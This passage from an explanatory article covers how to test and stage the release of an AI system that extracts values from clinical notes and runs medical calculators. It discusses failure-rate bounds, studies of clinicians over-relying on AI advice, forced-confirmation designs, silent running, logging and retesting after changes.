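A system can pass every test case and still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/*n*.

| Independent cases with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 |
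| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A tester therefore needs about 3,000 cases with no harmful errors to show that such errors happen in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. If one harmful error occurs, the tester needs about 4,700 cases in total to establish the same bound. As with the poker matches, the tester should fix the number of cases in advance.

The cases also have to be independent and typical of real use. Thirty notes, each written in two languages, give 60 answers but much less information than 60 different patients would. The corrected MedCalc-Bench has 1,100 cases but only 20 for each calculator, so a perfect score on one calculator would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 14%.

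Calculators are easy to test separately. A program can run thousands of made-up patients through the new calculator and an independently written one, then compare the results. The patients can cover every drug name the calculator accepts and values on both sides of every threshold. This would have caught the hydrocortisone bug. Testing extraction requires real notes and correct answers from experts, so most of the experts' time should go to that.

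If 1% of a test's reference answers are wrong, the test can't establish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, however many cases it includes. An expert should examine every apparent failure and a random sample of the apparent successes. The test should also include notes that lack a necessary value, where the right response is to say that the score can't be calculated.

### When people accept a wrong answer

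A doctor will usually see the result before it affects a patient, but may not catch the errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) had 457 clinicians diagnose patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own. Advice from an ordinary AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when the biased model also showed which parts of the X-ray it had relied on, and this smaller drop could be due to chance rather than the added explanation.

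Making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion seems to reduce overreliance more than explaining the suggestion does. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three ways of doing this: people had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait for it or ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did, but people liked the most effective ones least. The task was to replace an ingredient in a meal, so the size of the effect may differ in a hospital.

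Some experiments find little harm from wrong advice. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, doctors with AI help rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. They included the right diagnosis among their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for doctors without help. But GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%, so the doctors ignored a good deal of correct advice.

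The same pattern appears in other fields. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 106 experiments in which people with AI help usually did better than people alone. On average, though, they did slightly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

A builder therefore has to test the doctor and the hybrid system together. One way is to plant known errors among correct results in a simulated clinic, then count how many errors doctors catch and how many correct results they reject. If the system is wrong in 4% of cases and doctors catch half of those errors, errors still reach patients in 2% of cases, not counting correct results that doctors change.

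The forced check should be short and apply only to values that could change the treatment. For the 87-year-old man, the screen could show "weight 48 kg" beside the sentence it came from and ask the doctor to confirm the weight before showing the dose. Asking doctors to confirm every value would take longer and probably teach them to click without reading.

### Releasing the system in stages

The first stage is silent running, in which the system processes real patients' cases alongside current practice, but nobody treating them sees its answers. At 50 patients a day, 3,000 cases take 60 days. Experts then review the cases where the system and the doctors disagree, and should also review a random sample of those where they agree. Among 142 patients with atrial fibrillation, one of Roeschl and colleagues' models correctly identified 11 who needed a blood thinner although their doctor's score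 said otherwise, and 2 who might not need one. But both the model and the doctors missed another 2 who needed one, and reviewing only the disagreements would not have found them.

The next stage is limited use, perhaps with one calculator on one ward. Doctors see the answers and remain responsible for the decision. Before it starts, the hospital should decide what would stop it, such as one harmful dosing error or a sudden rise in the number of answers that doctors reject. It should add calculators one at a time, because success with a simple points score is little evidence that the system will handle EuroSCORE II correctly.

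In both stages, the system should log the note, the extracted values and the sentences they came from, the calculator and its version, the result, the text the doctor saw, and what the doctor did. An engineer can then rerun any failed case with the correct inputs and see whether the error disappears. The log contains patient data, so it needs the same protection as the medical record.

Any later change calls for another test, but not always the same one:

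| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New version of the language model | Extraction and the full system, along with the model alone, in case it no longer needs the calculator |
| New calculator code | Every rule and threshold with correct inputs, then the full system |
| New guideline or formula | The reference answers first, then the calculator and the full system |
| New hospital or style of notes | Extraction on a fresh sample of notes, starting with silent running |

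Guideline changes are easy to miss because they don't change anything in the system itself. The MELD score for liver disease, for example, now has a version called MELD 3.0. If a hospital adopts it but keeps the old expected answers in its tests, a calculator that still uses the old formula will pass every test, and a correct one will appear to fail.
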